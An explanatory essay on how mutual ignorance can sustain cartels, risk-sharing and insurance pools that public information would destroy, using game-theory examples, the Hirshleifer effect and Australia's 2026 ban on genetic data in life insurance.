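# When mutual ignorance sustains cooperation and insurance that transparency would destroy

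## How more information can leave everyone worse off

Mutual opacity is a situation in which no party knows some fact about the world, the others or itself that would change what it does. Economists and game theorists have found many arrangements that depend on it. Neighbours can insure one another against fire only while nobody knows whose house will burn. Some kinds of debt change hands easily because nobody examines the assets behind them. If someone publishes the hidden fact, the arrangement may collapse, and sometimes every party ends up poorer. In many other settings, transparency is better. Whether it helps or harms depends on how people respond to news when their fortunes are linked.

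### One seller and a weather forecast

Suppose a seller takes one cart to a park each day and must load it in the morning with either ice cream or umbrellas. Ice cream sells only in sunshine and umbrellas only in rain, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. The seller earns 1 with the right goods and nothing otherwise. Without a forecast, the seller earns 0.5 a day on average with either choice, and a perfect forecast raises this to 1. A worthless forecast would do no harm, because the seller could ignore it.

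A forecast is a signal, meaning anything a player observes that carries information about a hidden fact or action. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell called signal A more informative than signal B if, in every decision problem, a person can achieve with A any pattern of expected losses achievable with B. He proved that A is more informative whenever B is equivalent to A with noise added. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the theory to signals with infinitely many possible values. Having no signal is equivalent to having a signal that is pure noise. Free information therefore never harms a lone decision-maker who reasons correctly, because that person can always ignore it.

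### Two sellers and the same forecast

Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018) tells a version of the story with two sellers. They heard it from the economist Faruk Gul, who credited Howard Raiffa, who apparently credited Jack Hirshleifer. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) is the classic source on public news that spoils insurance. The story came without figures, so the ones here are illustrative. A seller who alone has the right goods still earns 1. If both have the right goods, the price falls and they earn 0.6 between them, or 0.3 each.

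With no forecast, one seller can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas. Each then has the park to himself on half of all days and expects to earn 0.5. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, because it satisfies each player's incentive constraint, the condition that the player gains nothing by breaking the agreement, given what that player knows. An umbrella seller who switched to ice cream would sell only on sunny days and would have to share those sales, so he would expect 0.15. An ice cream seller who switched to umbrellas would also expect 0.15. Both constraints hold because 0.15 is well below 0.5.

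Now suppose a weatherman correctly tells both sellers each morning, before they load, whether the day will be sunny or wet. On a sunny day, a seller with ice cream earns 0.3 if the rival also brings ice cream and 1 if the rival doesn't, while umbrellas earn nothing either way. Both sellers therefore bring ice cream on sunny days and, by the same reasoning, umbrellas on wet days. This is the only equilibrium, and each seller now makes 0.3 a day instead of 0.5.

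The game without a forecast has more than one equilibrium, and the sellers may not reach the good one. In another equilibrium, each seller tosses a coin every morning. This yields 0.325 each, which is still more than they get with the forecast.

Both sellers are worse off with a forecast when judged ex ante, before the weather is known. Ex post, once it is known, they may disagree about whether the forecast was harmful. On a sunny day, the umbrella seller gets nothing without a forecast but would have got 0.3 with one. Nearly all claims that ignorance benefits everybody are ex ante claims, and they will rarely persuade someone who has just had the bad outcome.

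### Why ignoring the news no longer helps

Each seller can still ignore the weatherman, but doing so no longer guarantees the old payoff. A seller who loads umbrellas every day sells nothing when it is sunny and, when it rains, competes with a rival who has also switched to umbrellas, so the overall payoff is 0.15. Blackwell's reasoning assumes that everything else stays fixed when one person learns something, but here the other seller has learned it too and acts on it.

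Information can also hurt when only one player receives it, provided the others know it has. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two manufacturers of the same good. Suppose the market price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If instead one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing its own, and the leader knows this, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18. The follower's best reply is 3 units, which earns it 9. The follower earns 7 less than before because it cannot credibly promise to make 4 units whatever it sees. Once the leader has made 6, sticking to 4 would earn the follower only 8.

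If the follower could watch in secret, the leader would go on making 4 and no harm would follow. Theorists have generalized this observation. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that the games with and without the extra information should be placed inside a larger game, in which the other players' information really does stay the same, rather than compared as separate games. A player who alone learns more then cannot end up worse off. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, also finds that free information has no negative value after dropping the assumption of common knowledge, under which everyone knows the set-up, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Neither result removes the harm to the two sellers, because each would follow the forecast even if he believed his rival had never heard it.

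### One constraint that holds on average, several that must each hold

The arithmetic behind the park recurs in most of the known cases. Take the umbrella seller and ask how much he gains in each kind of weather by keeping to the agreement instead of switching to ice cream. In rain he gains 1, since he earns 1 with umbrellas and nothing with ice cream. In sun he loses 0.3. Without a forecast he faces a single constraint, the average of the two:

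½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.3) = 0.35, which is above zero.

With a forecast, he faces a separate constraint on each kind of day. The rainy-day constraint holds easily. The sunny-day constraint fails, and the slack on rainy days can't offset this because he knows which day it is. An agreement that satisfies every separate constraint also satisfies the average, but one that satisfies the average can still fail a separate constraint. An uninformed player also has to pick one way of cheating for all circumstances, whereas an informed player can choose the most profitable way for each. Sugaya and Wolitzky say better information can hinder a cartel because it lets firms tailor their deviations in this way.

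A weak forecast need not do any damage. Suppose the public forecast is right with probability q. After a prediction of sun, the umbrella seller expects 1 − q from umbrellas and 0.3q from ice cream, so he keeps to the agreement as long as q is below about 0.77. Just above that point, both sellers switch to selling whatever suits the predicted weather, and each one's expected earnings drop from 0.5 to about 0.23. As the forecast improves further, earnings rise slightly, reaching 0.3 when it is perfect.

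Patience can also repair the agreement. In a repeated game the same players meet many times and can make later play depend on earlier play. This requires monitoring, meaning signals about one another's past actions, and in the park each seller can see the other's cart. Suppose they agree to keep their separate goods despite the forecast, and to follow the forecast for ever after if anyone cheats. On a sunny morning the umbrella seller can gain 0.3 by cheating, but he then loses 0.2 a day from tomorrow onwards. He keeps to the agreement if he values income tomorrow at 60 percent or more of the same income today, whereas without a forecast he would keep to it however little he valued future income.

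More information can also help. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), a survey of how the choice of what players learn shapes what they do, separates two effects. More information lets players fit their actions to circumstances, but it also adds incentive constraints. Which effect is stronger depends on the game, and partial disclosure may be best.

In one of their examples, two firms each decide whether to invest. A firm that invests gains 0.55 if the economy is in a good state and loses 1 if it is in a bad state, and the two states are equally likely. Each investment also benefits the other firm, by an amount we can set at 2 for illustration.

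- If the firms know nothing, neither invests, because the average return is negative. Each gets 0.
- If they know the state, both invest in good times only. Each expects 1.275.
- If a public agency recommends investing in every good state and in 55 percent of the bad ones, a firm that hears the recommendation just breaks even on its own investment and has no reason to refuse. Each expects 1.55.

The blurred recommendation does best because it gets the firms to invest in some bad states, where the investor loses 1 and the neighbour gains 2. Any gain to the neighbour above 1 would give the same ranking. Even an agency that cares only about the firms' profits should therefore withhold some information here. Partial disclosure can also be best for firms that are unsure about demand. An older result by Clarke was that such firms never want to share what they know, but Bergemann and Morris (2013),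 in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, considered a richer set of signals and found that the most profitable policy can lie between full sharing and none.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some small change to what a player observes will reduce the information and raise the player's payoff. But they measure information by a single number, and on any such measure "less" information can help even a lone decision-maker, so the theorem has little bearing on information in Blackwell's sense. In some games, shared harm cannot occur. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, news cannot hurt both, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, single out these games as ones where signals can still be ranked. *Positive value of information in games* covers situations in which, once the players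 have the information, a single outcome is best for all of them, so everyone benefits from knowing more. Shared harm arises in games between these two extremes, where players can gain together but also at one another's expense.

### What is hidden, and from whom

Players may be ignorant of one another's actions rather than of a fact about the world, such as the weather. The manufacturers were in this position when they chose output at the same time. Such ignorance can protect both sides. In an example from *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), a player who is certain to have her move observed chooses a safe option that leaves both players with 0, less than either expected when moves were hidden. When the observer could buy only a chance of seeing the move, a small chance helped him, but harm began once the chance passed a threshold.

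Players may also not know others' types or plans, such as whether a partner is honest by temperament or only as long as honesty benefits him, or whether he means to leave town next week. Or they may not know their own position. Two sellers who are about to draw lots for the pitch by the gate and the pitch behind the toilets can readily agree on how to split the rent. They will have more trouble agreeing after the draw, because each will then know which rule favours him.

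All of this concerns ignorance that the parties share. One-sided ignorance, where only one party knows the relevant fact, often has the opposite effect. Suppose seller A alone gets the forecast. A always brings the right goods, and B also brings them half the time, by luck.

| Who hears the forecast | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only A | 0.65 | 0.15 |
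| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A seller gains 0.15 by getting the forecast, whether or not the other seller gets it. Both would therefore pay up to 0.15 for one, and both would end up poorer. So the parties may all prefer mutual ignorance and still be unable to maintain it, unless something stops each of them from getting the information.

The better-informed party can also earn less than the other. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study two investors who each earn the value of a project if both invest, while a lone investor earns that value minus 1. Suppose the value is −1, 0.75 or 2 with equal chances. One investor, the expert, knows it exactly. The other sees only a signal that is always bad at −1, always good at 2, and equally likely to be good or bad at 0.75. In the only equilibrium, she invests when her signal is good, and the expert invests at 0.75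 and at 2. At 0.75 the expert invests alone half the time and expects to earn 0.25, while his partner expects 0.375. They earn the same in the other two cases. The expert knows the project's value, but because his partner's signal is random at 0.75, he can't predict whether she will invest in the one case where his profit depends on it. Awaya and Krishna point out that this compares two players within one game and doesn't show whether the expert would gain by knowing less.

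### Who counts as "everyone"

The forecast hurts the two sellers but helps their customers. Without it, anyone who wants an ice cream on a hot day finds one cart and pays the monopoly price, whereas with it there are two carts and the price is lower. "Everyone is worse off" was therefore true only of the players in the game. Customers also lose when cartels hide sales figures from their own members. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the market division they study puts production where it is cheapest but still restricts output as a monopoly would. In the investment example, the model contains only the two firms, so their extra profit from the blurred recommendation comes at no one else's expense.

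## Public news that arrives before people can insure

The forecast in the park cost the two sellers money, but their customers gained from it. When news destroys an insurance pool, by contrast, everyone can face more risk while the total amount of goods stays the same, so no third party gains what the members lose. When news reveals a risk before people can trade it, they lose the chance to insure against it. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect.

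### Two farmers and an early announcement

Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will yield 200 sacks of grain this year and the other 80, and that each field is equally likely to be the better one. Both farmers have logarithmic utility, meaning that their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume. They dislike risk, because falling from 140 sacks to 80 would hurt them more than rising from 140 to 200 would please them.

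In spring, before anyone knows which field is the good one, they sign a contract under which the luckier farmer will hand over 60 sacks. Each then has 140 for certain. Without the contract, each would face an even gamble between 200 and 80, with an average utility of

½ ln 200 + ½ ln 80 = ln √(200 × 80) ≈ ln 126.5.

The gamble is therefore worth the same as 126.5 sacks for certain. The average harvest is 140 sacks with or without the contract, so the contract is worth about 13.5 sacks to each farmer, at no cost to anyone.

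Suppose a surveyor announces which field is good before the farmers sign. The farmer with the good field refuses, because signing would now mean giving away 60 sacks for nothing. His neighbour wants to sign but can offer only a promise of help if the fields turn out the other way round, and both know they won't. They end up with 200 and 80 sacks. Ex ante, each has lost 13.5 sacks, but the farmer with 200 is now 60 sacks better off than he would have been under the contract, so he will approve of the announcement.

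A less accurate announcement does less damage. If the surveyor names the better field and is right three times in four, the farmers can still insure against the remaining uncertainty. The farmer he names now has an average harvest of 170 sacks, and at fair odds he can swap this for a certain 170, which leaves his neighbour with a certain 110. Before the surveyor speaks, neither farmer knows whom he will name, so each faces an even gamble between 170 and 110, worth 136.7 sacks. If the surveyor is right nine times in ten, the gamble is worth 131.5. The value falls gradually as accuracy rises, whereas the sellers' agreement in the park survived up to a threshold of accuracy and then collapsed. The difference is that a signed contract binds both farmers, so the news changes only the terms on which they will sign.

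### Hirshleifer's corn

Nobody has any insurance to lose in the numerical example in Hirshleifer's 1971 paper, so it illustrates something slightly different. Everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year everyone will have 200 in state *a*, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 in state *b*. They all have the same logarithmic utility and care equally about the two years. They can trade claims that each deliver one unit of corn next year if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise.

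Because everyone is alike, prices settle where nobody wants to trade, at 0.3 units of present corn for an *a*-claim and 0.5 for a *b*-claim. The *b*-claim costs more, although *b* is less likely, because corn would be scarcer in *b*. Each person's expected utility is 9.5370.

If one person secretly learns that *a* is coming, he can sell his 80 *b*-claims, which only he knows are worthless, for 40 units of present corn and use these to buy 133.3 more *a*-claims. He will then have 333.3 units next year instead of 200. If he learns that *b* is coming, the opposite trade gives him 200 units instead of 80. Before he learns which state is coming, his expected utility is 10.2100, the same as if next year's harvest nearly doubled in both states. He can raise it to 10.8830 by putting his whole wealth into claims on the state he knows is coming at the old prices, publishing the news, and selling half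 of the claims after their price rises.

If an outsider announces the news to everyone at once, prices jump, but everyone is in the same position and has nobody to trade with, so they eat what they would have eaten without it. Expected utility stays at 9.5370. The community should pay nothing for the news, although each member would pay a good deal to hear it first. Whatever they spend on getting ahead of one another is wasted, and Hirshleifer compares it to mining gold to put more money in circulation. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, mentions a model by Berk in which people choose to buy information even though everyone, including the buyers, ends up worse off.

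Public news has some value once people can act on it. Hirshleifer lets each person give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 extra units next year in either of the two states. At the old prices everyone chooses *b*, where corn is more expensive. A public announcement that *a* will occur makes everyone switch to *a*, so each person has 202.5 units in that state instead of 200. Someone who learns this privately still invests for *b*, even though he knows it won't occur, because he can sell the claims to people who don't know. On these figures, private knowledge raises a person's expected utility by about ninety times as much as public knowledge does. The incentive to seek private information therefore remains far too strong even when the information is useful.

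### Unequal holdings

So far, public news has been useless or mildly helpful. It becomes harmful later in the paper, where Hirshleifer drops the assumption that everyone has the same endowment and supposes that the news comes out before the market opens. He gives no figures for this case, but his earlier corn example can be adapted to it. Half the people now own upland fields, which yield 400 in state *a* and nothing in *b*, and the other half own lowland fields, which yield 160 in *b* and nothing in *a*. Everyone still has 100 now, and the averages and prices are the same as before.

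If the market opens before the news arrives, owners of both kinds of land sell some of their own claims and buy some of the other kind. Upland owners are a little richer at these prices, so they consume 110 percent of the average and lowland owners consume 90 percent, both now and next year, in either state. If the news comes first, one group's claims become worthless before it can sell any.

| | Market opens first | News that *a* is coming | News that *b* is coming |
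|---|---|---|---|
| Upland owners' share of average consumption | 110% | 150% | 50% |
| Lowland owners' share of average consumption | 90% | 50% | 150% |

With early news, an upland owner's share still averages 110 percent and a lowland owner's still averages 90 percent, weighted by the odds of 0.6 and 0.4. The news only adds risk. For upland owners, this added risk is as bad as giving up about 12 percent of all their corn, and for lowland owners about 14 percent.

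Hirshleifer called this extra gamble a "distributive risk" and concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. If they could also use the news to invest better, they would have to weigh that gain against the added risk.

Jacques Drèze had already made this argument in his 1960 article "Le paradoxe de l'information". His summary in his *Curriculum Vitae* is that information can have negative value when several people are involved, and he adds that the article anticipates Hirshleifer's. Hatchondo agrees, and describes Hirshleifer as having formalized Drèze's argument. However, the only work by Drèze that Hirshleifer's 1971 paper cites is a later one on saving.

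### When everybody loses

Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, established general conditions under which better public information makes everyone worse off. One is that the economy has a representative agent, which means total demand for claims is what it would be if a single imaginary person owned all the wealth. Economists often use this imaginary person to judge policies. The upland and lowland owners satisfy the condition. The average share of consumption is 100 percent in every column of the table, so the imaginary owner doesn't care when the news arrives, although every actual person does. Schlee warns that a representative-agent model might therefore seriously misjudge the effects of better information even if it predicts prices and quantities well.

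Hatchondo lists two other situations in which Schlee found that better information typically hurts everyone: when there is no aggregate risk, and when some of the people are indifferent to risk. Aggregate risk is uncertainty about the total that a group will have to share. The two farmers face none, since their fields always yield 280 sacks between them, so they are uncertain only about who gets what. Hirshleifer's identical corn owners face only aggregate risk. A bad year hits all of them equally, so they can't insure one another against it, and early news of it leaves them no less insured. Most real risks are a mixture. A drought lowers the whole district's harvest and also ruins some farms more than others, and the Hirshleifer effect applies to the differences between farms.

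These results assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs and hears the same news. Hatchondo drops the second assumption. In his model, rich people can bear risk more easily than poor people, so they should buy the risky asset from the poor in exchange for safe bonds. But each person sees only the market price, some private hints about the asset and his own income. A poor person infers from his own bad luck that many others are also poor and therefore keen to sell. If the price is still high, he concludes that the asset must be good and keeps it. Rich people make the opposite inference and buy less than they should. More precise information brings their opinions closer together, which encourages the trade, but the Hirshleifer effect discourages it, and either effect can be larger. If the hints are public instead, people no longer disagree, and more precise information no longer has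 a benefit.

### Trading before the news

The farmers who signed in spring lose nothing if a surveyor arrives in summer, and neither do landowners who have already traded. Once the upland owners have sold part of their *a*-claims and hold 110 percent of average consumption in both states, an announcement moves prices but gives nobody a reason to trade again. A round of trading before the news therefore removes the whole loss. Marshall, whom Hatchondo quotes, said that news has no value and does no harm once people have insured, but that they would pay to suppress or delay news that arrives before they insure.

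Hirshleifer himself considered the effect that bears his name the less realistic case, because he thought it more reasonable to assume that people have already traded before the news arrives. He worried more that people would spend too much on producing public news, because each of them expects it to prove him right. His example is a horse race that costs $100 to run and is worth $5 to society for identifying fast horses. An owner who is sure of winning and expects to make $90 by betting won't pay for the race alone. Two such owners will pay for it together, although they can't both be right.

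To insure before news arrives, people need a market for the risk and need to know when to use it. Hirshleifer conceded that no economy could run markets for every contingency, but the source of the news can at least control its timing. The US Federal Reserve has announced its interest-rate decisions on dates fixed in advance since 1994, but in January and April 2001 it cut rates between meetings. Banerjee and Seccia, whose study Hatchondo describes, found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings and none before those two cuts. If some of the usual trading comes from people insuring themselves, the surprise cuts caught them uninsured. Two episodes are thin evidence, though, and trading volume doesn't distinguish hedging from betting on the decision.

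Some news is about risks that people had no earlier chance to insure against. A genetic test, for instance, reveals a risk that a person has carried since before he was old enough to sign a contract.

### Contracts people can walk away from

Trading before the news arrives also works only if people keep to the contract afterwards. Villagers who help each other through bad years, or countries that lend to each other, often have no court to enforce the deal, a problem economists call limited commitment. They keep to the deal because anyone who refuses to help today loses the help of others later. Limited commitment makes early news dangerous even when the news is about a risk that hits everyone alike.

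Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg (2009), in *Policy Announcements and Welfare*, prove this in a two-period model where each person's income in each period is high or low with equal odds. Before the second period, the government either taxes away everything or taxes nothing, again with equal odds, and it wastes whatever it takes. After seeing his first income, a person may leave the insurance arrangement and live on his own earnings, but if he stays, he is bound for the second period. As an illustration, suppose the high income is 100, the low income is zero, utility is the square root of consumption, and both periods count equally. If contracts were fully binding, everyone would have 50 whenever there was no tax.

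A high earner who knows nothing about the tax will give up at most 30.6 in the first period to keep his insurance for the second. If he learns that there will be no tax, he will give up to 43.8, because the insurance is sure to matter. If he learns that the government will take everything, he has no future income to insure and gives nothing. Early news therefore lowers the average gift from 30.6 to 21.9. High earners do equally well on average with or without early news, since the best arrangement leaves them just willing to stay, so low earners bear the whole loss.

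As with the umbrella seller, news replaces one averaged incentive constraint with several separate ones. *Relational Communication* (2019) reports the same problem in a model of a continuing relationship. It also finds that public information weakens the worst punishment the partners can threaten each other with, so they have less to lose by misbehaving.

Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg apply their argument to a central bank that announces changes in its inflation target a period ahead. Early notice helps firms set prices but disrupts how households share the risk of losing income. In a model calibrated to US data, the damage to insurance equals 18 percent of what people would gain from removing all economy-wide fluctuations. At reasonable levels of risk aversion, this damage outweighs the benefit of better prices. These estimates depend on households actually sharing risk through self-enforcing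 arrangements.

In each period of the tax example, everyone has the same information. *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) adds private information. Each household, or each small country, receives two hints about its own income in the next period, one public and one that only it sees. It can always leave the risk-sharing arrangement and live on its own income for good. If there is only one hint, of either kind, making it more accurate does harm. But when the private hint is accurate enough, making the public one more accurate helps.

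A country that privately expects a good year has less need of insurance, so the others must offer it better terms to keep it in the arrangement. This gives a country that privately expects a bad year an incentive to claim it expects a good one. The arrangement has to pay for honest reports, and that money no longer goes to whoever needs it most. Better public forecasts leave countries less to lie about, which reduces these payments. The forecasts still cause Hirshleifer's loss, but past a certain point the saving is larger.

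Denderski and Stoltenberg then compare how well public data predict income in each of 70 countries with how well consumption there is protected from swings in that income. The relationship is U-shaped. Countries with poor data share risk about as well as countries with good data, and those in the middle do worse. The researchers attribute this pattern to differences in how secretive governments are. Their fitted model implies that better public data would help every group, although the U-shape alone suggests that a country with poor data would lose by improving them a little. The model also implies that countries would gain ten times as much from publishing what their governments privately know as from better forecasts by the International Monetary Fund. Because nobody can observe how much a government privately knows, the researchers infer it by choosing the value that makes their model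 reproduce the observed risk sharing, so these conclusions depend on the model being right.

### Warnings that people can act on

The farmers could do nothing with the surveyor's news except refuse to sign. Suppose instead that the one with the poor field can use the warning to sow a hardier crop, which raises his harvest above 80 sacks. Before the news, each farmer then has an even chance of harvesting 200 sacks or this higher amount. He prefers that gamble to the 140 sacks he would get from pooling only if the higher amount exceeds 98, since √(200 × 98) = 140. Judged before the news, a warning that saves 10 sacks is therefore worse for both farmers than a contract without the warning, while one that saves 30 is better.

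Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, describe the two sides of this comparison as a "Blackwell effect", the gain from better decisions, and a loss of opportunities to share risk. According to Hatchondo, they also showed that in an economy with production, news about risks that nobody can trade always has positive value. This makes sense where there is no insurance to destroy, but it doesn't extend to arrangements that people can leave. In Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg's model, nobody can trade the tax risk either, yet news about the tax does harm by disrupting the insurance of other risks.

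*The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) makes a similar comparison for people who have no insurance contracts. These people can respond to a shock by changing what they do, as the farmer does with his hardier crop, or they can pass some of the risk to others by trading assets whose value the shock will affect. Public information makes it easier to adapt but harder to trade the risk, because nobody will take it on at the old price once everyone knows how it has turned out. Where trading protects people better, public information is undesirable even if it is free and precise. Gaballo and Ordoñez also find that the market supplies too little insurance even when the news is kept quiet, because individuals ignore the benefits their trading brings to others.

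## Genetic tests, personal risk scores and the insurance pool

Both farmers heard the surveyor name the better field, but in real insurance markets often only one side learns about the risk. Someone who has taken a genetic test may know her risk when her insurer doesn't, and this can do more damage than if everyone knew.

### Three regimes

Suppose two buyers each have 100 and would lose 90 if they fell ill. One has a 10 percent chance of falling ill and the other 70 percent. Both have the same logarithmic utility as the farmers. Insurers sell only full cover, and because they compete, they charge the average cost of claims.

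If nobody knows which buyers are high-risk, each is treated as a 40 percent risk, pays 36 and keeps 64. If everybody knows, the low-risk buyer pays 9 and keeps 91, while the high-risk buyer pays 63 and keeps 37. Before buyers learn which type they are, an even chance of keeping 91 or 37 is worth the same to them as a certain 58.0. This is less than the 64 they would keep if nobody knew, so it is another example of the Hirshleifer effect.

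If only the buyers know their risk, insurers must offer both the same price. Going without insurance is worth 79.4 to the low-risk buyer, so she will pay at most 20.6 for cover. At a price of 36 she leaves, and the insurers, left with only the high-risk buyer, raise the price to 63. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of those who privately know they are bad risks to buy the most cover.

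| Who knows the risk | Low-risk buyer | High-risk buyer | Value before anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Everybody | 91 | 37 | 58.0 |
| Only the buyers | 79.4, uninsured | 37 | 54.2 |

The high-risk buyer does no better in the third regime than in the second, and the low-risk buyer loses cover she would have bought for 9. Insurers could still sell her a policy at the low-risk price if it were too small to attract the high-risk buyer. It could cover about 16 of the 90, which would raise the last figure in the table to 56.3, still below 58.0.

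A pool can also survive some private knowledge. Low-risk buyers stay as long as the common premium is below 20.6, which it is if no more than about one buyer in five is high-risk.

### Australia's ban

A law that hides test results from insurers but not from buyers creates the third regime rather than the first. The Australian Parliament passed such a law, the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026), and the ban took effect on 8 October. An insurer deciding whether to sell someone life cover, or on what terms, must not rely on a risk assessment for which anyone asked for or used "protected genetic information". This includes test results and whether the applicant or a blood relative has had a test, plans to have one or has been advised to have one. Cueto (2026), in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, puts the penalties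 at up to A$1.65 million.

The ban replaces a moratorium that the industry set up in 2019. Under the moratorium, insurers could still ask for genetic test results if a customer wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover or A$200,000 of critical illness cover (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

Insurers may still ask about any disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a blood relative, even if a genetic test informed the diagnosis. A man whose mother has Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, can therefore withhold his own test result but not her diagnosis. The Australian Human Rights Commission (2025) objected that insurers can still infer risk from diagnostic information. Even so, the Australian ban is wider than some others. The American federal law of 2008 covers only health insurance, and Britain relies largely on a voluntary code (BioNews, *Australia bans life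 insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage*).

### Volunteered good news

The Australian law has an exception that lets insurers use a genetic test result if the customer volunteers it, consents in writing and isn't disadvantaged by its use. Nobody has to reveal a result, and nobody pays more for revealing one, but the exception can still shrink the shared pool if customers with good results reveal them to get lower premiums.

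Each child of a parent with Huntington's has a one-in-two chance of carrying the mutation. Suppose half of these children take the test, and those with a clear result send it to their insurer. Among the rest, the chance of carrying the mutation is now two in three. The insurer can raise its price for everyone with that family history who hasn't sent a clear result. The ban may not prevent this, because the insurer has used no genetic information about any of them.

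In the earlier example, if half of all buyers have taken a test and those with good news pay 9, the remaining buyers cost an average of 45 each to insure. An untested buyer who pays 45 keeps 55. If she takes the test, she keeps 91 after good news, and after bad news she can hide the result and still keep 55, so she seems to have nothing to lose. But as more people take the test, the premium for those who don't show a good result rises towards 63. Eventually everyone's risk is known, an outcome that was worth only 58.0 to each buyer before testing, compared with 64 when nobody tested.

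This process should be slower in Australia for two reasons. First, offering an incentive for genetic information counts as soliciting it, which seems to rule out an advertised discount. Second, a favourable result is most useful to people whom insurers would otherwise charge extra, such as those with a family history. The exception corrects an unfair price for them, which is a good reason to have it. The Actuaries Institute wanted to go further and require insurers to use any favourable result that a customer discloses.

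### How large is adverse selection?

Insurers object that customers will act on what they alone know. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Robert Howard, a past president of the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, asked members of parliament whether they wouldn't tell a son-in-law to buy a lot of life insurance if he turned out to carry a gene for an often fatal heart condition. The association of Australia's life insurers, CALI (2024), raised the same worry in a submission, but it called the long-term effect on premiums uncertain and supported a ban.

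People do behave as Howard expected when the stakes are high. Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) found in *Genetic Adverse Selection* that carriers of the Huntington's mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing and help at home. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes ownership rates of 10 percent in the general population, 50 percent among people at genetic risk and 50 to 75 percent among those who tested positive. Knowing one's family history therefore seems to account for much of the gap, and a test result for less.

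Huntington's is too rare to make an insurance market collapse by itself. The APOE4 variant is more common and doubles or triples the risk of Alzheimer's disease. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) cites research in which carriers were up to 5.76 times as likely to buy long-term care insurance or plan to. But in one trial of 148 people, there was no significant difference in purchases of life, health or disability cover in the year after they learned their risk of Alzheimer's.

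Azevedo and colleagues study polygenic scores, which predict common diseases by adding up the tiny effects of a million or more genetic variants. They use data on nearly 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, a medical research database, and imagine a policy, bought at 35, that pays a lump sum if the buyer gets a given disease by 65. Insurers see age, smoking, family history and other ordinary risk factors, and charge one price to everyone whose risk based on those factors is within a quarter of the average. They ask how widely risk varies within that group once buyers also know their scores.

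The average risk of prostate cancer in the group is about 5 percent. With the scores that Azevedo and colleagues cautiously expect in future, a man near the bottom of the group's risk range would know his risk was 0.4 percent and a man near the top would know his was 16.5 percent, but both would pay the same premium.

They then put such numbers into a simple market model of heart disease cover, set up so that 30 percent of people buy cover when nobody has a score. That share falls to 21.4 percent with today's scores and to zero with expected future scores. Both results assume that everyone has a score and uses it rationally. If only one person in ten has a score, there is little adverse selection, however good the scores are. Likewise, in the three-regime example, the premium rises only from 36 to 37.4 if a tenth of buyers know their risk.

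This helps to reconcile findings that seem contradictory. The Cancer Council (2024), which campaigned for the ban, said that evidence from the United States, Canada and Britain showed little or no adverse selection. Two studies for Canada's Privacy Commissioner, quoted on openparliament.ca, predicted that a ban would have no significant effect on insurers "at the present time, and in the near future". Those conclusions make sense when few people have been tested and most tests look for rare mutations, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if family doctors handed out polygenic scores. Britain's National Health Service has already begun trials meant to inform millions of patients. Life insurance may remain viable longer than critical illness cover, because existing scores predict length of life poorly.

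### Reclassification risk

If insurers may use everything they learn, adverse selection disappears, but a customer whose health worsens faces a higher premium. This reclassification risk is the loss from the second regime spread over a lifetime. Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, compared the two problems in monetary terms.

"Equilibria in Health Exchanges: Adverse Selection versus Reclassification Risk" uses three years of insurance choices and medical claims to estimate the health risks and risk preferences of a large American employer's staff. It then simulates a market in which everyone must buy one of two health plans, one covering about 90 percent of costs and the other about 60 percent.

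When insurers are banned from basing premiums on health, sicker people choose the generous plan, its premium rises, and healthier people leave until everybody has the plan that covers 60 percent of costs. A person would pay $619 a year to have the generous plan at its average cost instead. When insurers may sort customers into four health groups, more people buy generous cover in any given year, but their premiums change with their health. At age 25, someone with typical risk aversion would be willing to pay $3,082 a year until 65 to live under the ban instead. That is about five times the $619 cost of adverse selection and about half of average medical spending.

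The result depends partly on how income changes with age. Handel and colleagues first assume that income stays the same throughout life. If it rises with age and people can't borrow, pricing by health helps them by lowering their premiums when they are young, healthy and short of money. This advantage disappears if insurers are also allowed to price by age.

The obligation to buy matters more for genetic testing. Healthy people in the simulation can move to a less generous plan but can't leave, whereas nobody has to buy life insurance. In the three-regime example, hiding the risk from insurers gives 54.2 if the low-risk buyer can leave, compared with 58.0 if insurers can see the risk. If both buyers must stay, hiding it restores the full 64. Handel and colleagues' figures therefore strongly support banning health-based prices where cover is compulsory, but offer much weaker support where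 it is voluntary.

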